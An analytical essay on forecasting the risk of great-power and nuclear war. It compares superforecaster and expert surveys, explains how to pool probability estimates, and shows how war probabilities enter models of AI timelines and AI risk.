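From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to estimate the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. They discussed their forecasts in teams and tried to persuade each other. One aim was to learn whether people who forecast the near future well hold different views about the distant future.

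By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

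Individual participants did not beat a rule that always predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule. These simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

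Only one of the 38 questions seems to have been about war. It asked whether a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by 2024. Two other nuclear questions with that deadline were about the number of warheads and the number of nuclear-armed countries. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster put the chance of such an attack at 1.5%, and the median of the four nuclear experts who answered was 2%. The Brier scores of these two forecasts on this question differ by less than 0.0002, so the equal accuracy of the two groups is almost no evidence of how well they forecast war.

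Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the risks by 2100. So a reader can't choose between a high and a low estimate of nuclear risk by checking who was right about hydrogen prices or AI benchmarks. But this doesn't show that skill fails to carry over, because luck strongly influences anyone's score on 38 questions, which would weaken the correlation even if a real connection existed.

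### How likely is a nuclear catastrophe?

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on these short-range questions, but they disagree considerably about nuclear catastrophe. In the 2024 survey, Williams and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, while a sample of the American public said 10%.

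The two groups' forecasts overlap. The middle half of the experts' forecasts ranged from 1% to 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from 0.15% to 2.3%. The table compares the medians with those from the 2022 tournament.

| Outcome | Asked in | Nuclear experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon kills over 1,000 people by 2030 | 2022 | 4.5% | 4% |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people by 2045 | 2024 | 5% | 1% |
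| Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity by 2030 | 2022 | 1% | 0.5% |
| The same by 2050 | 2022 | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| The same by 2100 | 2022 | 8% | 4% |
| Nuclear weapons leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 2022 | 0.55% | 0.074% |

In the tournament, the two groups almost agreed about the chance of a single deadly attack, but their estimates differed by a factor of two for the death of a tenth of humanity and by a factor of seven for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, than about the chance of nuclear conflict. However, only thirteen nuclear experts answered the questions about catastrophe.

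The superforecasters' estimates are inconsistent between the two studies. In 2022 they gave the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, a chance equivalent to roughly 0.06% a year. In 2024 they gave the death of 10 million people a chance of about 0.05% a year. Any war that kills 800 million also kills 10 million, so the second figure should be higher, probably by a wide margin. Some of the forecasters were different, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine was more recent in 2022, which may explain some of the gap, but a reader should not treat 1% as a precise result. The experts' medians are in the right order, at 0.12% a year for the worse outcome and 0.25% for the milder one.

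The historical record provides little basis for choosing between the experts' 5% and the superforecasters' 1%. The chance of avoiding such a catastrophe from 1945 to 2024 would have been 82% at the yearly risk implied by the experts' median and 96% at that implied by the superforecasters', a ratio of less than 1.2 to 1. The formula used earlier for great-power war gives 11% when applied to the same 79 years, but it would give the same answer for any event that has not happened since 1945, however extreme, so it is a poor guide to the most extreme ones.

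Participants also estimated how much various policies would reduce the risk.

| Policy | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications among leaders of all nuclear-armed states | 25% lower | 15% lower |
| Reviews by each state of how its weapons could go off or launch by mistake | 20% lower | 10% lower |
| Shared assessment of AI in nuclear command, and a pause on high-risk uses | 20% lower | 7% lower |
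| These and three other policies together | 50% lower | 42% lower |

The groups nearly agree on the proportional effect of the whole package, but the median expert expected it to reduce the risk by 2 percentage points and the median superforecaster by 0.3. (Halving 5% would remove 2.5 points, but each figure is a median of individual answers, so they don't match exactly.) Neither group thought these policies were likely to be adopted. The median expert gave the communications network a 15% chance of adoption, and the median superforecaster gave it 10%.

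### Whether war starts, and what happens next

Most of the disagreement between the two groups is about what would happen after fighting began. Williams and colleagues also asked about conflicts before 2030 that would kill more than 500 people in one calendar year. Participants then estimated how likely a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 would be if each conflict occurred. The last two columns below are approximate, because each figure is the group's median risk of catastrophe multiplied by the median factor by which its members would raise that risk if the conflict occurred.

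| Conflict before 2030 | Experts | Superforecasters | Catastrophe if it happens: experts | Catastrophe if it happens: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia | 5% | 1.8% | 16% | 3% |
| Russia and another NATO member | 10% | 5.5% | 15% | 2% |
| United States and China | 10% | 6% | 9% | 2% |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 25% | 19% | 12% | 2% |
| India and Pakistan | 20% | 6.5% | 7% | 1% |
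| United States and North Korea | 4% | 2% | 9% | 2% |
| North and South Korea | 8% | 3.3% | 8% | 1% |

The fivefold gap in the headline figures exaggerates how much experts and superforecasters disagree about great-power war itself. The experts' probabilities of conflict are between 1.3 and about three times as high as the superforecasters'. For a war between the United States and China, the experts say 10% and the superforecasters 6%. The groups disagree more about how likely a catastrophe is if a conflict occurs, with the experts' probabilities four to eight times as high.

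Only 36 experts and 11 superforecasters gave usable answers about how an American war with China would change the risk. The increases in risk also reflect more than the effects of the fighting. A participant who learned that Russia and the United States had fought might decide that their leaders were more reckless than they had seemed, and raise the estimate for that reason too. But for the policies, the researchers asked participants to consider only direct effects.

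If the risks of American wars with Russia and China were independent and constant, the experts' forecasts would imply about a 24% chance per decade of at least one such war, and the superforecasters' forecasts about 13%. The superforecasters' figure is within the 6% to 16% range based on the years since 1945, and the experts' figure is above it. But the forecasts use a threshold of 500 deaths, which should make both figures somewhat higher than they would be with the usual threshold of 1,000.

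Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records, has put the chance of a direct great-power conflict this century at 23.5%. The historical formula, based on the peace since 1953 and with *a* at 0.5, gives a similar 30% for the years to 2100. Spread evenly over about 75 years, Samotsvety's estimate comes to 3% or 4% a decade, much less than the 13% implied by the superforecasters' answers about just two pairs of countries. If the superforecasters' yearly risk lasted until 2100, the chance of at least one such war would be about 65%.

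Samotsvety and the superforecasters may have had different sizes of war in mind. They may also believe that the next few years are unusually dangerous, which would reconcile the figures. Or the difference may follow the pattern in the 1997 forecasts, where people asked about a century gave a lower yearly risk than people asked about a decade. Whatever the reason, dividing a forecast for the century by the number of decades may give far too low a figure for the next decade.

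Skilled forecasters can also disagree enormously. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London within a month. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that the highest estimate was 0.02% and the lowest 0.000000005%, a ratio of four million to one. The median of such estimates is still usable, but adding or removing one or two forecasters could change it a lot.

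### Do experts overrate the danger?

One explanation for the gap is that nuclear experts overrate the risk they study. People who already worry about nuclear war are more likely to enter the field, and the field's importance depends on others sharing that worry. Some results suggest this. In the 2024 study, experts who chose to answer questions about Korea gave a median 28% chance that Korea would be the cause if a catastrophe occurred, compared with 20% from the other experts. In the 2022 tournament, the nuclear experts' median probability of extinction was about three times that of experts on other subjects.

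Other results show that attachment to one's own subject explains little of the gap. In the 2024 study, only the Korea specialists gave significantly higher estimates for their own region than their colleagues did. In the tournament, nuclear experts and experts on other subjects both gave an 8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. And in 1997, nuclear specialists gave lower estimates of nuclear war than generalists did, at least for the first 25 years. A more general readiness to expect disasters might explain more of the gap, since the tournament's other experts also included people who study catastrophes.

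Williams and colleagues also asked participants to guess the median expert's answer, because people who can do this tend to forecast other things well. The median estimate of catastrophe was 25% among the experts who guessed worst and 2% among those who guessed best. This might mean that the highest estimates come from people who know the field less well, but anyone with an extreme opinion who assumes that colleagues share it will also guess badly. When the experts instead guessed each other's answers about events before 2030, the better guessers gave higher estimates of catastrophe, so these results don't favour either group.

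### Do superforecasters expect too little change?

The other explanation is that superforecasters are too quick to assume that things will stay as they are. They earned their title on questions about the next few months, when the status quo usually continues.

Their record on AI supports this explanation. Across four AI benchmarks and competitions, superforecasters gave the progress that occurred an average chance of 9.7%, while experts gave it 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

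Multiplying the superforecasters' estimates of war by a similar factor would be a mistake, though. AI was already improving quickly, so they could have done better by extending the trend, whereas a great-power war would break a trend of more than seventy years. They have also overestimated change. Their median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the real figure was 0.01 million. In the 2024 nuclear study, they gave higher probabilities than the experts did to Iran acquiring nuclear weapons by 2030 (30% against 25%) and to some other country doing so (5% against 1%).

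Their low estimates of catastrophe therefore seem to reflect a more specific belief that leaders will avoid using nuclear weapons on a large scale, even during a war. Participants who gave low estimates mentioned the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 and the fear of retaliation. They may be right, but their reasoning resembles the argument that Putin would not invade Ukraine because it would harm Russia too much, and it has the same weakness if a leader judges the harm differently. Neither explanation seems strong enough to justify ignoring either group. On the narrower question of whether great powers will fight, the two groups' answers are close enough that a forecaster can use both.

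### What the questions due by 2030 could settle

Some of the conflicts in the 2024 study would be good evidence about which group forecast better if they happened. Fighting between India and Pakistan that killed more than 500 people in a year would favour the experts' forecast over the superforecasters' by about three to one. Fighting between the United States and Russia would favour it by nearly as much. An invasion of Taiwan would matter far more to the world but would provide little evidence either way, because the two groups' forecasts, 25% and 19%, are similar.

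Peace would be weaker evidence. If the seven conflicts were independent and none happened by 2030, the outcome would favour the superforecasters by about 1.5 to 1. On a logarithmic scale, more than a third of that advantage would come from the India-Pakistan forecasts, where the groups differ most. The conflicts are not independent, so the evidence would be weaker still.

The tournament's nuclear questions for 2030 will be even less useful for separating the groups, because both put the chance of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people at about 4%. But when all the 2030 questions close, the Forecasting Research Institute will be able to check whether the people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about the risks by 2100. That would be a better test than the first 38 questions, though most of the questions are again about subjects other than war.

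A smaller comparison should be possible sooner. Williams and colleagues asked both groups how many people would die in the war between Russia and Ukraine during 2025, and how many in other conflicts involving nuclear-armed states. Scoring those answers would show which group better understood the wars already under way. But only a war between nuclear powers could test the largest disagreement, which is how often such a war would become a catastrophe.

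## How can survey answers be combined with base rates and other forecasts?

Forecasters can't simply average estimates of great-power war risk from experts, superforecasters and the historical record. The estimates cover different periods and different events, and they rely on much of the same evidence.

### One scale for different forecasts

A 10% chance of war within five years is a more worrying forecast than a 10% chance within twenty. Converting each to an annual hazard, or chance per year, makes them comparable:

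annual hazard = −ln(1 − *p*)/years,

where *p* is the probability for the whole period. PS21's experts gave a mean estimate of 18.5% for fighting between the United States and China within twenty years. The natural logarithm of 0.815 is −0.205, so the annual hazard is 0.205/20, or about 1.0%.

| Source | Event | Stated chance | Annual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical record since 1945 or 1953 | War between any great powers | 6–16% in 10 years | 0.6–1.7% |
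| TRIP scholars, 2014 (mean rating) | US–China war | 19% in 10 years | 2.1% |
| PS21 experts, 2015 (mean) | US–China fighting, no minimum deaths | 18.5% in 20 years | 1.0% |
| Nuclear experts, 2024 (median) | US–China fighting, over 500 deaths in a calendar year | 10% by 2030 | 1.8% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 (median) | The same | 6% by 2030 | 1.1% |
| Metaculus, 2025 | US–China war | 15% before 2035 | 1.8% |
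| Samotsvety | Direct conflict between any great powers | 23.5% in some 78 years | 0.3% |
| Metaculus | World war with at least 10 million deaths | 22% before 2050 | 1.0% |
| Lugar's experts, 2005 (median) | Nuclear attack anywhere, by anyone | 20% in 10 years | 2.2% |
| Atlantic Council, 2025 (share of respondents misread as a probability) | World war, no minimum deaths | 41% in 10 years | 5.3% |

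The 2024 experts, the superforecasters and Metaculus answered nearly the same question, so it is fair to compare their estimates, which range from 1.1% to 1.8%. Most other comparisons in the table are not fair. PS21's 1.0% covers one pair of countries, while Samotsvety's 0.3% covers every pair of great powers. The wider event should be more likely, so the two groups disagree by more than the threefold gap suggests, unless Samotsvety had a much larger conflict in mind. Lugar's question included a terrorist bomb and left out a conventional war between great powers, so its 2.2% is no guide to the risk of such a war. The figure in the last row is more than twice as high as any other, but it comes from applying the formula to a number that isn't a forecast.

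Adding the annual risks for separate pairs of powers helps with some of these mismatches. PS21's mean estimates for conflict between the United States and China, NATO and Russia, and Russia and China add up to 2.8% a year, or about 24% a decade, if the risks are independent. The medians add up to 1.9% a year, or 17% a decade. These totals are closer in scope to the historical 6% to 16%, though PS21 also counted fights too small to be wars.

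The formula spreads the risk evenly over the period, which may not be what the forecasters believed. A Metaculus question by Barnett (2020) collects forecasts for the date of the next war between great powers, using a fairly broad list of powers. The median was April 2045, and the middle half of the distribution ran from July 2035 to December 2069. Counted from late 2025, these dates imply a hazard of about 3% a year until 2035, 4% for the following decade and 3% after that. Only 19 people contributed, so the higher hazard in the middle decade may not be meaningful.

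Questions that cover longer periods tend to produce lower annual probabilities, as they did in the 1997 forecasts of nuclear war by Tetlock's generalists. In November 2025, the related forecasts on Metaculus's *US China war before 2035* page gave a 2.5% chance of active warfare before 2027 and a 15% chance of war before 2050. The first works out to about 2.2% a year and the second to 0.7%. It is therefore safer to combine forecasts that originally covered similar periods.

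It also helps to check how many years a forecast covers before using its annual rate. Williams and colleagues list PS21's 6.8% chance of an enormous nuclear war as 0.45% a year, but over the survey's twenty years it is 0.35% a year. They give the survey's deadline as 2030 in one place and as 25 years in another.

### Averaging the log-odds

Once the forecasts cover the same period and roughly the same event, a common way to pool them is to convert each to log-odds and take a weighted average. The probabilities and weights in this example are illustrative.

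| Source | Chance of great-power war in ten years | Log-odds | Weight | Weight × log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 8% | −2.44 | 0.5 | −1.22 |
| Superforecasters | 4% | −3.18 | 0.3 | −0.95 |
| Experts asked for a probability | 12% | −1.99 | 0.2 | −0.40 |
| Pooled estimate | 7% | −2.57 | | −2.57 |

A log-odds of −2.57 means odds of 0.076 to 1, or a probability of about 7%. If someone replaces the experts' 12% with the misread 41%, the pooled estimate rises by about a third, to almost 10%, even though the experts have only a fifth of the weight.

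An ordinary weighted average of the probabilities would rise further, from 7.6% to 13.4%. Averaging log-odds is less sensitive than ordinary averaging to a forecast that is much too high, but more sensitive to one that is much too low. If the superforecasters had said 0.01% instead of 4%, the log-odds method would give 1.2% and the ordinary average 6.4%. A single forecast of zero would make the log-odds estimate zero, whatever the other forecasts were.

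*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes each weight as how much the person combining the forecasts trusts the source. For war, that trust should depend on the source's track record, its independence from other sources, the format of the question, and how well the question matches the event. The 0-to-10 ratings that Maliniak and colleagues collected should therefore get less weight than probabilities from the same scholars would, and a forecast about Taiwan should get little weight in an estimate of war between Russia and NATO.

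Track record is the hardest of these to use. Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, finds that standard accuracy measures break down as events become rarer, and proposes measures that stay stable in simulations even for one-in-a-million events. But with no great-power wars to score, the weights still have to be based on people's records on other questions.

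Some evidence supports giving the base rate about half the weight. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of more than 100 books and articles, cites two studies in which experts saw a statistical forecast and then adjusted it. Combining the statistical forecast with the expert's adjusted one was more accurate than using either alone, and equal weights worked best on average. However, most forecasting research concerns subjects such as weather and consumer demand, where the statistics are much better than a count of great-power wars.

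The exact weights matter little when the forecasts are reasonably close. In the example, equal weights give 7.3%, and weights of 0.5 for the experts, 0.3 for the base rate and 0.2 for the superforecasters give 8.6%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The right way to combine two forecasts depends on whether the forecasters have different evidence. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) derives the correct rule for several cases. Suppose that two experts start from a base rate of 8% and both arrive at 12%. If they have read the same reports, the second expert adds no information and the combined forecast is 12%. If their evidence is independent, each has a separate reason to raise the odds of war by about 57%, and applying both increases gives 18%. Multiplying the two experts' odds together gives less than 2%, which is too low because it counts the base rate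 twice.

The worked example has a milder form of this problem. It gives the base rate half the weight, but the superforecasters and experts have probably considered the base rate too. Forecasters can also read published surveys. In the 2024 study, Williams and colleagues gave experts and superforecasters links to the same background information.

In effect, the example starts from 8% and, in log-odds, moves 30% of the way to the superforecasters' estimate and 20% of the way to the experts'. If the superforecasters had already taken full account of the historical record and the experts' views, the best estimate would be their 4%. If both groups had started from 8% and used entirely separate evidence, applying both adjustments in full would give 6%. So double counting could change the estimate by a few percentage points at most here. It would matter more if both groups' estimates were on the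 same side of the base rate.

Experts may not have used the base rate in their survey answers. fp21 describes an experiment in which forecasters received good advice from an algorithm. Those with national security experience were more likely to ignore the advice and were less accurate than the others. This is a reason to keep the base rate as a separate source, even if this causes some double counting.

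Surveying more people does little to help if they all know the same things. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, give a formula for the total weight of *k* equally good experts, where one expert alone would have a weight of 1:

total weight = *k*/((*k* − 1)ρ + 1).

Here ρ is the correlation between the experts' information. If ρ is 0.8, 110 experts together deserve only 1.25 times the weight of one, and if it is 0.5, they deserve about twice the weight. Nobody seems to have measured ρ for experts on war, but it is probably high, since they follow the same news and read each other's work. A large sample is still useful for finding the typical opinion, because it averages out individual quirks.

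### Why extremising is risky for rare events

Extremising means pushing a pooled forecast further towards 0 or 1, as the Good Judgment Project did. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains the reasoning with a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one flip land heads, and both put the chance of heads on the next flip at two thirds. If they saw the same flip, two thirds is correct. If they saw different flips, someone who knew about both would say three quarters, higher than either expert's answer.

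Pushing an averaged forecast towards 0 or 1 often improves it in practice. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that, in its model of how information is divided among forecasters, a small push is more likely to improve the average than to make it worse, though improvement is not guaranteed.

Methods that make forecasts more extreme can easily move them in the wrong direction when the event is rare. Most of these methods push forecasts away from 50%, but Lichtendahl and colleagues argue for pushing them away from the base rate. It rains in Phoenix on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain there is bolder than a 30% forecast, although it is closer to 50%. Similarly, experts who put the chance of war at 12% when the base rate is 8% are warning of a higher risk than usual. Raising their odds to the power of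 1.5 pushes the forecast away from 50% and lowers it to 5%, which is below the base rate. Pushing equally hard away from the base rate raises it to 15%.

Lichtendahl and colleagues tested their approach on about a million home loans, of which 8.5% ended in default, and on 73,000 used cars, of which 12% were defective. It was more accurate than existing methods. Those events are about as rare as war in the example, but a bank can use data on a million loans to learn how much to extremise. No such data exist for great-power war, and the forecasters probably rely on much of the same evidence, so it seems wiser not to extremise at all.

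### Rankings, trends and reasons

Surveys may deserve more weight for purposes other than estimating the overall risk of war, such as dividing that risk among flashpoints. Suppose a forecaster accepts 7% as the chance of a great-power war in the next decade. PS21's median hazards for NATO and Russia, the United States and China, and Russia and China are in a ratio of roughly 4 to 2 to 1, so the forecaster could assign the three pairs about 4, 2 and 1 percentage points. This uses the experts' judgement of how likely each war is relative to the others and ignores their estimate of the total.

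Such rankings can go out of date. Carnegie Corporation of New York reported that the scholars TRIP surveyed in 2014 also considered a US war with Russia more likely than one with China. The nuclear experts surveyed in 2024 considered war with China more likely.

Yes-or-no surveys also measure changes better than levels, provided the wording and the kind of respondent stay the same. In the model used earlier for the Atlantic Council's results, the unknown threshold cancels out of the comparison if people keep the same one from year to year. A rise from 41% to 55% in the share answering yes would then mean that the typical expert's odds of war had risen by about 42%. A forecaster who trusted this completely would raise an estimate of 7% to almost 10%. The size of the change is uncertain, however. If experts' opinions were twice as spread out as the model assumes, the same rise would mean that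 the odds had doubled.

Some organisers design surveys to study changes like this. In 2020, the Niehaus Center, Georgetown University and William & Mary asked scholars about future conflict and cooperation, partly to learn how the pandemic had affected their expectations. Other apparent trends come from comparing different polls. Williams and colleagues report that the share of American adults who thought a nuclear war within ten years was likely rose from 34% in February 2022 to 67% in February 2024. The first figure comes from YouGov and the second from Statista, so differences between the polls may explain some of the rise.

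Experts' conditional judgements also look more useful than their headline numbers. In the 2024 study, experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about the risk of nuclear catastrophe but nearly agreed on how much a war would multiply it. Experts estimated that fighting between the United States and Russia would multiply the risk by 3.1, and superforecasters estimated 2.8. For fighting between the United States and China, the estimates were 1.8 and 2. A forecaster could take the multiplier from the experts and the starting risk from another source. Because the two groups nearly agree, it matters less which group's multiplier the forecaster uses, though both groups could be wrong.

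*Is the risk of nuclear war rising* (Apps, 2015) gives figures from PS21's survey that allow a similar calculation. Dividing the chance of a nuclear exchange by the chance of any fighting suggests that a war involving North Korea would go nuclear about 35% of the time, compared with 18% for a war between NATO and Russia and 12% for one between the United States and China. These estimates are very rough because they are ratios of rounded averages.

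The reasons behind the answers can be more informative than the numbers. About half of the experts in the 2024 study would raise their estimate of catastrophe if a nuclear weapon went off by accident, but roughly 15% of participants would lower it, because the shock might push governments to make their weapons safer. Someone who saw only the median, which was no change, would miss this disagreement.

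Open questions can also bring up dangers that the organiser had not thought of. Scoblic (2023), in *The Uncertainty of the Unthinkable*, asked 100 nuclear professionals to name the main nuclear dangers to the United States now and in 2043. Of the 50 who replied, 78% listed Russia among their top three current concerns, but only 24% did so for 2043. Half named American political dysfunction as an important influence on future dangers, which a list of possible wars would not have included. Twenty respondents then worked out scenarios of how nuclear dangers might develop. Most participants found the exercise useful, but few said it had changed their opinions. fp21 found little evidence that such methods work, partly because their users have shown little interest in testing them.

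### How much do experts add?

The best argument for giving experts more weight is that a base rate doesn't take current events into account. If China announced a blockade of Taiwan tomorrow, the base rate for the next decade would still be 6%. People who know the governments involved might recognise that something had changed, as the German researchers did before the invasion of Ukraine. Tetlock's nuclear specialists also beat the base-rate rule over 25 years.

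Expertise seems to help most when people use it methodically. In research that fp21 reviews, forecasters who considered historical analogies in a structured way were accurate 46% of the time, compared with 32% for the others. Accuracy rose to 60% for those who thought of several analogies or had direct experience of one. Left to themselves, people avoided the technique because it was hard work, and a tick-box survey does nothing to encourage it.

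The argument for giving experts almost no weight is that international politics offers them few chances to learn from their mistakes. Scoblic calls it a "low-validity domain", where causes are unclear, feedback comes late and experience does not necessarily produce skill.

Even people with excellent information can disagree widely about the risk of war. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, compares the judgements of two men who managed the Cuban missile crisis together. President Kennedy thought the chance that the Soviet Union would go to war had been between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put the risk at no more than one in 100, at least thirty times lower than Kennedy's estimate.

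This dispute has only a small effect on the pooled estimate. Removing the experts from the example and keeping the other weights in proportion lowers the result from 7.1% to 6.2%. Experts who give probabilities are worth including, since they may have noticed something that the other sources don't reflect, and the estimate changes little if they are wrong.

The case for including a yes-or-no survey is much weaker. Depending on the threshold respondents used, the 41% could reflect a median estimate of 8%, 21% or 44%. With a weight of 0.2, these would give pooled estimates of 6.5%, 8% and 10%. The survey doesn't show which is right, so it adds very little to the base rate and the superforecasters' estimates.

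### Better surveys

Organisers could make their surveys much more useful by asking for probabilities. Williams and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which replacing numerical forecasts with broad ranges made them less accurate. But experts may resist. Tetlock told a conference that prominent forecasters have little reason to give explicit numbers, since "The best they can do is tie" (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). Organisers could reduce this reluctance by scoring people privately and publishing the scores without names.

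Organisers should also define the event, and for a world war they could use Metaculus' rule. Nobody seems to have measured how much a definition would change the Atlantic Council's results, but the organisers could find out by including one on half of the forms.

Asking half of the respondents for the chance of war and the other half for the chance of peace would measure the effect of the wording and help correct it. If one group put the chance of war at 12% and the other put the chance of peace at 93%, the second answer would imply a 7% chance of war, and the midpoint of 9.5% would be a better estimate than either.

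Survey organisers could score respondents' accuracy if they added questions that close within a year or two. Williams and colleagues included several with a 2026 deadline and offered prizes for accuracy. fp21 reports that people forecast better when they expect others to judge their accuracy rather than their reasoning process, and that feedback improves later forecasts. The scores would help identify respondents whose probabilities are badly off, though good scores on short-term questions would be only weak evidence of skill at predicting a great-power war.

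Organisers should also publish the individual answers, without names. Scouras shows why with the Lugar survey, in which 79 experts estimated the probability of a nuclear attack within ten years. Their answers ranged from 0 to 100%, with the largest group at 1–9% and another peak at 50–59%. Some experts in that second group may have thought the odds were about even, while others may have meant that they had no idea. Readers can't tell which, because Lugar published no reasoning or assumptions. With individual answers, readers of PS21's survey could also have noticed immediately that the labels for means and medians were swapped.

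Researchers can also use individual answers to check whether people contradict themselves. For example, someone might say that a catastrophe would become less likely whether or not a certain event happened. In the 2024 study, Williams and colleagues had to drop at least one forecast from 50 of the 151 participants, though the dropped forecasts made up less than 5% of the total.

It would also help if experts wrote down their reasons. Josh Rosenberg, who works with Tetlock's research team, persuaded a reluctant nuclear expert to put a number on the risk of nuclear war, to find out exactly where the expert disagreed with Samotsvety's forecasters. Careful answers take time but need not be very expensive. Williams and colleagues paid their participants $525 each on average before prizes, or a little under $80,000 in total.

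## How should war probabilities enter AI risk models?

Some forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) need a probability of war as an input. A war could destroy the factories that make advanced chips, which would slow AI development, or it could push governments to deploy AI systems before anyone knows how to control them. A modeller therefore has to decide what a war would do to AI before estimating how likely the war is.

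### War as a cause of delay

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, give one of the most explicit calculations. They estimated the chance that by 2043 AI will do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less, which they call transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence). They broke this outcome into ten steps, such as inventing the algorithms and building enough chip factories. They estimated the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones succeeded, then multiplied the ten probabilities.

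"Transformative AGI by 2043 Is <1% Likely" multiplies the probabilities of ten steps, one of which is avoiding derailment by war. The paper puts the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, and the chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past the deadline at 75%. This gives a 30% chance of derailment, and so a 70% chance of avoiding it. The product of all ten steps is 0.4%.

In a chain like this, the result is proportional to the probability of war. The table varies that probability and holds the other nine steps fixed.

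| Chance of severe war by 2042 | War factor | Chance of transformative AGI by 2043 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.57% |
| 5% | 96% | 0.55% |
| 40% (their estimate) | 70% | 0.40% |
| 71% | 47% | 0.27% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's conclusion that the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 is below 1% would hold whatever they assumed about war. It depends on other steps, such as the 16% chance that AGI becomes cheap enough to run. Those steps deserve more scrutiny than the war factor because estimates of the time until AGI have fallen quickly in recent years, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The war factor matters more for later dates, when the other steps are more likely to succeed. For 2100, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders get 41% with a war factor of 90%. Lowering that factor to 70% would reduce the result by nine percentage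 points, to 32%. The same change in the 2043 model would reduce the result by about a tenth of a point.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 40% rests partly on a misreading of surveys. In three polls of international relations scholars, 6%, 11% and 7% of respondents expected China to use force against Taiwan within a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried treating these shares as yearly probabilities, which gives about 8% a year and 71% over fifteen years. But the share of scholars who expect an attack is not the probability of an attack, even when the share is small. They admitted that their interpretation was rough and found an estimate from six superforecasters more reasonable. Its median for a deadly conflict over Taiwan was 14% in five years, or 36% over fifteen. The polls therefore set only the top of the range they considered, and even 71% would not have changed their conclusion.

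The length of the delay is also very uncertain. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, cites one estimate that other chipmakers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It cites another that world microprocessor production would fall to its early-2000s level for perhaps 15 years. Bloomberg Economics (2026) calculated that losing Taiwan's production would cut the world's supply of the most advanced logic chips by 62%. It also estimated that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would reduce world economic output by 9.6% in the first year, assuming that nobody used nuclear weapons or struck either country's homeland. The model does not cover AI progress.

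A rule of thumb from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about a race between the leading American and Chinese AI companies, can roughly fill that gap. Its forecasters estimated that about half of past AI progress came from better algorithms and half from more computing power. If a war stopped the growth in computing power and changed nothing else, progress would continue at half speed. A 20-month disruption would then delay progress by about 10 months, and a 15-year disruption would delay it by seven and a half years. The real delay could be longer, since researchers also need computing power to test new algorithms. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, another forum post, uses the same rule to simulate an invasion in March 2026. The simulation assumes that the invasion happens, so a forecaster still has to weight the result by the probability of one.

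In *AI 2027*, China's leaders consider invading or blockading Taiwan, but only because of America's lead in computing power. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* objects that a war could easily start for other reasons, before either government takes AGI seriously, and that the overall forecasts from the group behind *AI 2027* do not mention the possibility. The criticism is fair. Forecasters can reasonably model only a peaceful world, as the post accepts, but they should label the result as conditional on peace and preferably estimate how likely peace is.

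### War as a source of danger

Other writers include war because it could make AI and other technologies more dangerous. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord calls great-power war a risk factor, meaning something that makes other disasters more likely even if it would not destroy humanity by itself. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century (extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) at about one in six. He guessed that roughly a tenth of this risk, or a little under two percentage points, would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight. His estimate covers every kind of catastrophe, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so it can't be used directly in a model of AI risk.

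In *Formosa*, McGuire and Ottinger estimate how much an invasion of Taiwan would add to the risk of a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. They average the forecasts of experts and superforecasters to get a 10% chance of such a disaster from AI or biology. They assume that 40% of this risk is avoidable, that 75% of the avoidable part needs international coordination, and that 65% of the part needing coordination depends on cooperation between the United States and China. About two percentage points of risk therefore depend on the two countries working together. If an invasion reduced the prospects for cooperation by 33%, it would add 0.64 percentage points to the total risk.

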